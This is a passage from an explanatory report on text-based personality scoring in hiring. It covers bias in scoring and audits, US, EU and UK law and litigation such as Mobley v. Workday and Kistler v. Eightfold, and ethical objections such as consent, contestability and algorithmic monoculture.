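Developers can instead remove features that reveal a group, such as those that Booth and colleagues say carry a lot of information about gender. If a feature has nothing to do with the trait, removing it may even improve the score. If it carries information about both the group and the trait, the developer has to trade accuracy against equality, and Booth and colleagues point to methods that search for the best combinations of the two. *Identifying and mitigating ethnicity bias in structured interview responses*, a paper from the text-interview company Sapia,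 compares how much information about ethnicity is in over 300,000 raw answers and in the trait and skill scores derived from them. It recommends feeding the derived scores, not the raw text, into a hiring model. This only helps if the derived scores are fair, which they aren't if the model that produces them treats dialect as a sign of poor self-discipline.

The direct way to reduce dialect bias is to train a model on pairs of texts, one in dialect and one in standard English, until it gives both the same score. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes this kind of training. Translating every answer into standard English before scoring would be easier, but it would probably make the scores less accurate, as editing by language models did in tests by Sourati and colleagues.

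Adding or subtracting points according to an applicant's group would close any gap at once, but US law forbids it in hiring.

A vendor can shrink the gap between groups by making its scores less accurate for everyone. Suppose it mixes random numbers into the scores until the new ones correlate at only .50 with the old. The gap halves, from 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations, and the ratio rises from .63 to .80, which meets the guideline. But the correlation with job performance also halves, from .07 to .035. An employer who sees a vendor's fairness figures should therefore ask for the accuracy figures from the same version of the product.

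### What an audit of pass rates misses

An audit of pass rates compares the share of each group that passes. It catches a large gap in average scores, but pass rates can be equal even when the score is accurate for one group and close to random for another. Detecting that difference in accuracy requires a second measure of the trait or of job performance for people in both groups, and an employer has no performance data for the people it rejected.

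Small groups are a problem even for the simple comparison. Suppose 50 applicants belong to a minority group, and a much larger group of other applicants has a pass rate of exactly 20%. If the score is fair, the ratio of the two pass rates will still fall below .80 by chance in about one audit in five. If the score has the 0.3 gap from the first example, the ratio will still be .80 or higher in about three audits in ten. Booth and colleagues had only four non-binary students and left them out of the analysis. An auditor who combines characteristics, for example to study older women from one ethnic group, will soon have groups that small.

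Discrimination against disabled applicants is the hardest to detect. Employers in the US generally may not ask about disability before making a job offer, so they have no pass rates to compare. Even if they did, an overall pass rate for disabled applicants could hide harm to dyslexic applicants, because different disabilities affect writing differently. Testing the software directly would work better, for example by recruiting autistic and dyslexic volunteers and comparing their scores with ratings from people who know them well.

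Dialect bias also escapes notice because application forms ask about ethnicity and not about how people speak. Swapping names in an audit would miss it too. Törnberg's models rated Black names as more hireable than white ones, so such an audit would have found no bias against Black applicants, even though the same models gave lower ratings to the dialect that some Black applicants speak. Rhea and colleagues note that much of the auditing literature treats the absence of adverse impact as a minimum and not as the goal.

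## What the law says about decisions on individual applicants

Employers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom may generally score applicants' personalities from what they write. No general law there specifically bans the practice, but rules on discrimination, disability, background reports and automated decisions all restrict it. If the customer service applicant loses the job because software scored her 38 for extraversion, whether she has a legal claim depends on where she applied, where the text came from, how much the recruiter relied on the score, and whether the scoring puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

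### Disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements shut out Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was closely related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

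Since 1991 a disparate-impact case has had three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

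Under the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact has to validate it as job-related. Promotional literature, testimonials and the number of companies using a test do not count as evidence, so Crystal's 85% accuracy and its Fortune 500 customers would not help an employer. The employer usually has to show a statistically significant link between the score and job performance.

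A text-based personality score would have trouble meeting this requirement. The estimated correlation of .07 with job performance would shrink to about .05 in the employer's own data, because supervisors' ratings contain random error. The employer would need to follow about 1,300 hires to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close such complaints by the end of September. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions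 by race to avoid liability. The Office objects in particular to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that links scores to performance and 25 for a study showing that a test measures the trait it names.

The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law as presuming that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Its examples include aptitude tests and SAT scores but not personality scores. Still, an employer could easily argue that conscientiousness plausibly matters in customer service, and under this standard it might not need any study of its own software. The third step would also become harder for applicants, because an alternative has to match the original on cost as well as effectiveness. A structured interview predicts performance far better than a text-based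 score, but an employer could refuse it because it takes staff time. An applicant might do better to propose dropping the score, which costs nothing and loses very little accuracy.

According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling. It also does not address age discrimination. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September 2026 defending the disparate-impact doctrine. Applicants can still sue, but a rejected applicant knows only her own result, and a disparate-impact claim requires pass rates for whole groups. If no agency is willing to demand those figures, she has to find a lawyer who will sue to get them.

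### Disability and medical examinations

The Americans with Disabilities Act gives applicants a claim that doesn't depend on pass rates. It forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, even one person because of a disability, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and necessary. In 2022 the EEOC gave an example close to text scoring, in which a personality test asks about optimism and an applicant with major depression answers negatively and loses the job. The EEOC said the test may have screened her out because of her depression. It removed this guidance from its website in January 2025, but the statute hasn't changed.

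The ADA also bars employers from requiring a medical examination before they make a conditional job offer. *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) is the leading case on when a personality test counts as one. Rent-A-Center made employees who wanted promotion take a set of tests that included 502 items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Psychologists use the MMPI to help diagnose mental illness, and some of its items concern symptoms such as hearing voices. The company argued that no psychologist had interpreted the results and that it had scored them only for job-related traits.

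The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against the company. It relied on EEOC guidance that lists seven factors for deciding whether a test is a medical examination, including whether a health professional gives or interprets it, whether it is designed to reveal an impairment, and whether people normally take it in a medical setting. One factor can be enough. The court found that the MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, so it was a medical examination even if the company used it for another purpose. The guidance generally doesn't count tests of honesty, tastes and habits as medical examinations.

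Under this test, an extraversion score inferred from an applicant's answer about an angry customer is probably not a medical examination, but a neuroticism score is a less clear case. Dukanovic and Krpan tested a chatbot that reports separate scores for anxiety and depression, and an applicant could argue that these scores reveal an impairment even if the vendor calls them personality. The vendor would reply that psychologists use the same words for ordinary differences in mood. *Karraker* concerned a questionnaire that clinicians already used, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover software that infers moods from prose.

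The same rule also bars interview questions likely to draw out information about a disability. If a chatbot asks how an applicant coped with a stressful period, then asks for more detail because the answer was short, the applicant may describe an illness.

The ACLU has used these rules against several companies over hiring tests. In May 2024 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, alleging that the company had deceptively marketed its tests as free of bias. One of them, the personality questionnaire ADEPT-15, asks about traits close to the characteristics of autism, according to the complaint. In March 2025 the ACLU filed complaints against Intuit and HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who did not get a promotion after an automated video interview and was advised in feedback to practise active listening.

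In its October 2026 complaint about Emotify, Criteria Corporation's facial-expression test, the ACLU also argues that the test is a medical examination because it resembles clinical tests for autism. This argument follows the reasoning of *Karraker*. None of the three complaints is mainly about inferring personality from text. The Aon complaint comes closest on personality, although ADEPT-15 is a questionnaire, and the HireVue complaint comes closest on software that interprets what people say.

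### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit about automated hiring concerns Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use it. He says they all rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday in February 2023 and alleges that its algorithm-based screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers and so can be directly liable.

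Age discrimination has become the largest part of the case. In May 2025 Lin allowed a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software in the relevant period, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday then argued that the disparate-impact rule in the age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants, a view that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

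On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on four plaintiffs' amended complaint (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She held that California's Fair Employment and Housing Act can apply to the screening of people who live and apply outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools at its California headquarters. She also held that Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct even if its customers are not. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a new theory about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. The ruling decided only which claims may go forward. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates, and Workday says it considers only job qualifications.

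The June ruling also allowed a disability claim to proceed from a plaintiff who, according to HR Dive, has asthma and survived cancer. She alleges that the tools treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of poor health and screen people out for them. If courts accept that gaps in a CV can serve as a proxy for a disability, an applicant with depression could make a similar argument about word choice. The applicant would have to show that the software lowered their score for wording that is common among people with depression.

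The plaintiffs may struggle to get evidence about bias. In late May a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, the underlying facts about how the tools perform are still available to the plaintiffs. They may therefore have to repeat the analysis themselves.

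Personality is a small part of *Mobley*. In an earlier complaint, Mobley alleged that many applications required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and that such tests were likely to disadvantage people who, like him, have depression or anxiety. Those are tests that applicants take, not inferences from their writing. The dispute is mostly about how the software ranks and rejects applications, and no ruling so far has depended on a personality score inferred from text.

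### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026. They say that Eightfold secretly compiles reports on applicants, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to know about such reports and correct them. They don't need to prove bias to win on this claim. The case began in state court and later moved to federal court.

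This is the American dispute closest to text-based personality scoring. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the platform labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads their applications. In the National Law Review's summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the scores create inferences about personality, behaviour, aptitude and intelligence. They want the court to decide whether Eightfold had to tell them about the labels, not whether the labels are accurate.

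The 1970 Act defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on, among other things, a person's character, general reputation or personal characteristics, and is used to decide on credit, insurance or employment. A personality score seems to fit that description easily. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) similarly says that the argument for treating a tool's output as a consumer report grows stronger as the tool moves from organising facts such as job titles to generating judgements about a candidate's qualities.

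It is harder to determine whether the seller of the score is a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. Eightfold denies that it is one. In a July 2026 brief described in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it calls itself a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. The plaintiffs allege that it scraped data on more than a billion workers. When Eightfold filed the brief, the court had not yet ruled on its request to dismiss the case.

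If the plaintiffs win, an employer would have to tell applicants in a separate document that it will get a report on them, and obtain their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer would have to give her a copy. She could dispute mistakes, and the agency would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. That could be hard to do with a score that puts nearly four in ten people in the wrong half for a trait.

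The result would affect some products more than others. Crystal and Humantic AI predict personality from LinkedIn profiles, often without the person taking part, which resembles what the plaintiffs say Eightfold does. Sapia scores the answers applicants give in its chat interview, so it could argue that it only processes what the applicant supplied for the employer, or rely on the Act's exemption for a company's own dealings with the consumer. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a chatbot has probably not bought a report, so this Act may not help the applicant.

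In 2024 the federal consumer bureau said that the Act could cover algorithmic scores for hiring, which broadly supports the plaintiffs' position. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts shouldn't stretch a decades-old consumer law to settle a matter that belongs to legislators.

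### State and city rules

California has the rules that apply most directly to text-based scores. Since 1 October 2025, regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act have covered any automated system that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision. Their examples include tests that measure personality traits or "cultural fit" and software that analyses word choice in online interviews. An employer may use such a system, but if an applicant sues for discrimination, the court can consider whether the employer tested it for bias. This gives vendors a reason to publish the kind of testing data Workday has kept privileged.

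From 1 January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require larger businesses in California to tell applicants before using automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision such as hiring. Applicants will be able to ask how the technology reached its result. In many cases they will also be able to opt out, but an employer won't have to offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job, the technology works for that purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer claiming this exception for a personality score would have to defend the score's accuracy.

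Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It takes effect in July 2027 and protects existing workers. The bill's definition of "worker" in June covered employees and contractors but not applicants, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026). That version also banned systems that predict a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions" for use in employment decisions. The ban in an earlier draft, described by the California Senate, expressly included inferring "personality" and "emotional state". Summaries of the bill that passed differ on whether the ban on prediction survived. Epstein Becker Green lists it, but CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) doesn't. AB 1883, signed the same day, also concerns people already at work. It bans AI surveillance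 that infers workers' emotional states, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has covered discrimination through AI in hiring. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI for hiring decisions, whether or not its use results in discrimination. In May, the state proposed detailed rules that would have required employers to name the product, its purpose and the categories of personal data it collects. It withdrew the proposal on 2 June, so employers must still give notice but have no official list of what to include. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews to applicants and get their consent beforehand.

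Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and assess their systems' impact every year, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it in April 2026, with the Justice Department's support. In May the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which mostly requires notice and disclosure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. From October 2027, Connecticut will require similar notices to applicants, including which kinds of personal data the software uses and how it assesses them. Texas's AI law bans only tools that employers use with the intent to discriminate, so a personality score that was unintentionally biased would be lawful under that statute.

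Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and ten business days' notice to candidates. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability or age. They don't test whether a score measures anything, so a tool that scored applicants at random could meet the requirement. The law applies only where the software's output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Enforcement was weak for years, and Mills reports that the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. Since January the city has begun investigating on its own initiative and issuing fines.

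### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Some systems in listed areas are exempt from this classification, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are not. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Scoring an applicant's personality is profiling, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by calling the score a minor aid to the recruiter.

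High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, records, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the vendor must state in its instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A figure of "85%" with no metric would be hard to defend under that rule. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. An employer that uses a general chatbot to score applicants could take on the vendor's duties, because the Act treats anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use as its provider.

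The Act's ban on AI that infers emotions in the workplace, which has applied since February 2025, doesn't cover personality scores based on written text. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. But the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and the guidelines say that inferring emotion from the content of a written text falls outside the ban. A personality trait also isn't an emotion. The ban would therefore cover a video interview tool that infers nervousness from an applicant's voice, but not software that gives a neuroticism score based on a transcript of the same interview.

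The Act's separate ban on "social scoring" might apply to some text-based scores. It covers classifying people over time by predicted personality characteristics, among other things, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. An applicant rejected for a score based on years of Facebook posts could argue that the ban applies. The employer could reply that the Commission's guidelines allow lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose.

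Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Regulation's introduction mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then demand human review of the decision and contest it.

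In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited when companies can avoid this rule by having a person sign off on the decision. Companies had assumed for years that a signature was enough. In the case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

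The same reasoning applies to a vendor that sends a recruiter a "match score". If the recruiter regularly rejects people with low scores, the vendor may legally be making the decision. Under a February 2025 ruling about an Austrian credit check, the person can also get an understandable explanation of how her score was produced. An applicant in Berlin who scored 38 for extraversion could therefore ask what in her data led to that score, while applicants in most American states have no such right.

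### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions entirely by software on most legal grounds, provided they have safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and one factor in judging this is how far the decision relied on profiling.

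The older, stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including data about health. A neuroticism score might count as health data if it reveals a mental health condition, though a vendor would say that it describes ordinary temperament. If a regulator treated the score as health data, the employer would generally need the applicant's explicit consent, and it is doubtful that consent is valid when refusing means losing the chance of a job.

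The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name, and some collected far more data than they needed, building databases from job sites and social media without people's knowledge. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. The regulator didn't single out personality scores, but a tool that infers extraversion from a scraped profile also assesses people without their knowledge.

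### What a human reviewer changes

Vendors often say that their scores only support a recruiter's decision. The legal value of that statement varies a good deal.

| Rule | Effect of having a person make the final decision |
|---|---|
| Title VII and the ADA | None. The score is still part of the selection procedure |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | None, if the score is a consumer report |
| California's discrimination rules | None. They cover systems that "facilitate" a decision |
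| California's privacy rules, from 2027 | Can take the decision outside the rules, if the reviewer understands the score, looks at other information and can change the outcome |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Often takes the tool outside the law, if the score is one factor among several |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | None. Human oversight is one of the duties |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Takes the decision outside the rule, unless the reviewer draws strongly on the score |
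| UK rules since February 2026 | Takes the decision outside the rule, if the involvement is meaningful |

Under American law, an employer whose final selections are balanced may still face a discrimination claim over one step in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state promoted enough Black candidates overall, but a written test at the start had disqualified a disproportionate number of them. The Supreme Court held that the people who failed the test could still sue. A personality score that decides who gets an interview is a similar barrier, however carefully a manager then chooses among the people interviewed.

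When a person gets involved matters in Europe too. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter thoroughly reads only the top 100 files, the other 400 people have had a solely automated rejection. Sellers cites a survey in which half the employers said their tools reject up to 50% of applications before anyone looks at them.

A reviewer also needs something to check the score against. According to CDF Labor Law, California's SB 947 requires reviewers of dismissals and discipline to corroborate the software's output with evidence such as work product, personnel files or witness interviews, and bars the employer from using an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate. No such evidence exists for most applicants. A recruiter who rereads the answer about the angry customer can't tell whether the score of 38 is right, and may start to see the writer as shy.

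### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough point out that it applies whatever technology an employer uses. Discrimination law covers a rejection whether a manager or a program made it, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* makes the same point about consumer reports. Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025. He called it overbroad and said that it duplicated existing regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"*. He signed the narrower version a year later.

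*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt, who directs the Technology and Work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for how employers use electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is an overstatement for hiring in California, where discrimination rules expressly cover personality tests and word choice. It is closer to the truth in states without such rules, now that the federal agencies have stepped back.

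American law mainly restricts scores that treat groups unequally, and a score can be wrong without doing that. If the software misjudges men and women, and Black and white applicants, equally often, someone with an inaccurate score of 38 usually has no discrimination claim, even if the score predicts nothing. The Guidelines require validation only after a disparity appears. A win for the plaintiffs in *Kistler* would change this for some products by imposing a duty of accuracy towards each person.

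Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 947 cites a study by Angelina Wang and colleagues of 47 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals. They concluded that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits, and that developers and users should have to show that a tool does no harm. The EU's high-risk rules partly follow that approach, because the vendor must document its system before selling it. In the United States, the applicant has to present evidence first, and she often doesn't know that a score exists.

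## Objections that do not depend on accuracy

Even if the customer service applicant's extraversion score of 38 is right and she is less outgoing than most people, she could still object that she never agreed to a personality test and had no way to respond to the result. She could also object that the employer should have looked at what she can do, or that every other company she applies to uses the same software.

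### Text written for another purpose

People who post on LinkedIn or Twitter expect others to read their posts, but few expect software to turn those posts into a neuroticism score years later. An employer can reply that people use LinkedIn profiles to advertise themselves to recruiters, and so invite recruiters to judge them. That is a fair answer for the profile, but it is weaker for tweets and doesn't cover what the audit of Humantic AI found.

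Rhea and colleagues found that Humantic AI scored some CVs as if they were LinkedIn profiles. To find out why, they uploaded CVs that contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, then fake CVs that were blank except for that email address. They used only their own accounts and their own or invented addresses. Humantic AI gave the fake CVs the same personality scores, along with a name, photo and job history from LinkedIn. It had stored the connection between the two addresses and used it whenever the email address appeared again.

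The link also worked in the other direction. When the researchers submitted a CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the scores for the linked LinkedIn profile changed. They warn that someone could use this to attack another person's profile.

Humantic AI took a reference's email address from one participant's CV and linked it to the participant's LinkedIn profile. If the reference, who had only agreed to vouch for the participant, later applied for a job through the same software, the employer might see the participant's scores. In another case, the software linked a pop star's Twitter account to a software engineer of the same name.

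Humantic AI's website had a form for opting out by email address, username, LinkedIn address or phone number. The form didn't seem to work. After the researchers entered participants' details, the old scores stayed on the dashboard, and a new account produced scores for the same people. The software also went on scoring deactivated LinkedIn profiles. The company may have fixed these faults since 2021. But even a working opt-out helps only people who know that the company has their data.

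Employers can avoid most of this by using only what applicants submit for the job. Grunenberg and colleagues took this approach partly because some applicants have no active social media accounts or have posted very little, and others may not want recruiters looking through their personal data.

Applicants who need the job will probably agree to a personality analysis even if they would rather refuse. The same is true of a typing test, though, and few people think typing tests are wrong. Pressure to agree is a stronger objection when a test measures more than the job requires, so it matters whether the employer has a legitimate reason to know the trait.

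### How people react to their own profiles

Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues studied how people respond to this kind of profile in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015). According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the 18 volunteers came from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area. An iPad app generated a profile of each volunteer from their Facebook posts or tweets, and Warshaw then interviewed them.

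Volunteers in a small 2015 study found their personality profiles "creepily accurate" and disliked the idea of sharing them in many situations, but were willing to do so because they saw social risks in refusing. The researchers also saw signs of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying to control something because they expect to fail. A job applicant has more to lose by refusing than these volunteers did, so her consent is weak evidence that she is comfortable with the test. However, people may have since become more used to such profiles, or more suspicious of them.

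Metro Silicon Valley reported that all but one of the volunteers, including some who rarely posted, agreed with their profile. Some of the profiles were probably wrong, because text-based models of the time were only modestly accurate. But the volunteers trusted the "expert" algorithm, so they felt unqualified to make major changes. If applicants react in the same way, some will accept a wrong score even when the employer shows it to them and asks for corrections.

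### Nothing definite to dispute

An applicant can't easily contest a personality score that software inferred from her writing. She could use court records to correct a false bankruptcy in a background report, and if an examiner added up her marks incorrectly, someone could add them again. But an extraversion score of 38, inferred from thousands of words, gives her no single statement to disprove. She can insist that she is outgoing, but the employer may have bought the software out of distrust for what applicants say about themselves.

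American legislators had a similar worry about credit and employment reports more than fifty years ago. According to the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which began the *Kistler* case against Eightfold, Senator William Proxmire described a company with files on 45 million people that covered drinking, marital trouble and adultery, based largely on information from neighbours. A Senate report argued that a person who doesn't know why he was rejected "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him". Kistler made the same complaint about Eightfold's scores, according to *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026): "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue."

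An explanation would help less with a personality score than with a credit file. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, discuss how an explanation can help someone who is refused a loan by exposing improper reasons such as race, showing her what to improve, and letting her correct false information. A text-based score may contain no false information to correct. A job applicant who is told that she wrote "I" too often can improve her score by rewording her answer, without becoming more outgoing. An explanation of one person's score usually can't expose improper reasons either, because that takes a comparison of many applicants.

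An employer could let applicants appeal a bad score by having a person reread their answers or hold a second interview. But an appeal is useful mainly because scores can be wrong, so this objection depends partly on accuracy. If every score were right, which no current model comes close to achieving, no appeal would change one, and an applicant who could not appeal would lose only the chance to know the reason for the score and respond to it.

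### Being judged on a disposition

An employer who rejects an applicant for being an introvert rejects her for what she is like, regardless of what she has done. In *Personality Discrimination and the Wrongness of Hiring Based on Extraversion*, Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) compare this with hiring by race or sex. They use two principles to explain why racial and sexual discrimination is wrong. Under the Relevance Principle, employers should hire on what is relevant to job performance, and under the Fairness Principle, they should hire on features people can control. They argue that hiring people for their extraversion violates both principles in a significant number of jobs.

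They also have to show that introverts are a group that employers can discriminate against. An employer who refuses to hire people with green eyes is odd, but eye colour makes almost no difference to how others treat a person. Introversion affects how people are treated in many settings, although less than race or sex does. To show how one-sided the preference for extraverts is, they imagine a job advertisement for someone shy who prefers to be left alone. They don't argue that hiring for conscientiousness is necessarily wrong, and they accept that this trait may be more relevant to work than extraversion is. They think hiring based on neuroticism could well be wrong.

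The Relevance Principle makes Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen's argument depend partly on evidence. Extraversion is a weak predictor of performance across all jobs, but an employer who could show that outgoing people sell more would satisfy the principle for sales staff. The Fairness Principle would rule out too much by itself, because people can't choose their height or much of their intelligence, yet a basketball team may prefer tall players. The comparison with racial discrimination is also difficult, because if a shop's customers preferred white staff, race would affect sales, but most people would still think it wrong to hire by race. Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen acknowledge other accounts of discrimination, such as those based on disrespect. If racial discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, preferring extraverts may be much less like it.

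One of their examples makes a better case against the scores. An employer turns down an unintelligent applicant because the job involves difficult problems. If she had learned to solve such problems anyway, the employer would have hired her, so intelligence was only a stand-in for the skill. Similarly, a quiet person may have become very good at calming angry customers. Her score of 38 would then be a poor guide to her work even though it described her temperament correctly, and the employer could have learned more by asking what she did when a customer shouted at her.

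Employers can answer that hiring requires prediction, and that a degree is also a stand-in for ability. This is a good answer for conscientiousness, because dependability is close to what most employers want. Adding a perfect copy of the questionnaire's conscientiousness score to a structured interview would raise the correlation with job performance from .42 to about .47, if the score and the interview were unrelated. An employer who judges only conduct and skill would give up that gain, but real text-based scores would add almost nothing.

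### The same people rejected everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary choice usually doesn't wrong the people it rejects. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she has no duty to applicants to choose staff efficiently. Exceptions include racial discrimination and broken promises about the criteria. But when many employers use the same algorithm, the people it rejects may lose access to a large share of the available jobs. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. The only justification for a rule that works is its benefit to the company, and Creel and Hellman think that may not be enough.

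More accurate software could therefore make this problem worse. The small language models that read students' CVs agreed on who was extraverted no more often than chance, so an applicant whom one of them marked down might well have done better with another. If every tool measured extraversion correctly, even tools from competing companies would mark down the same people.

The best evidence of repeated rejection comes from hiring games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers that used pymetrics. Its games measure traits such as trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It reuses an applicant's results if she applies for another job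 through pymetrics within 330 days.

On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants for a position. If they had rejected applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which was also more than chance would predict. Applying more widely helped. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations.

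For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions. But the experimenters had made the fictitious CVs equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how well they suit the work, so independent recruiters would also turn some of them down repeatedly. It is therefore unclear how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

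Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the strongest reply to the argument from scale. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without a job as separate algorithms would. Suppose two companies each hire one of three candidates. If they share a ranking, the first company hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so being rejected by one doesn't mean being rejected by both. One candidate is left without a job, just as with separate rankings. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past the software is worth much to someone who isn't hired.

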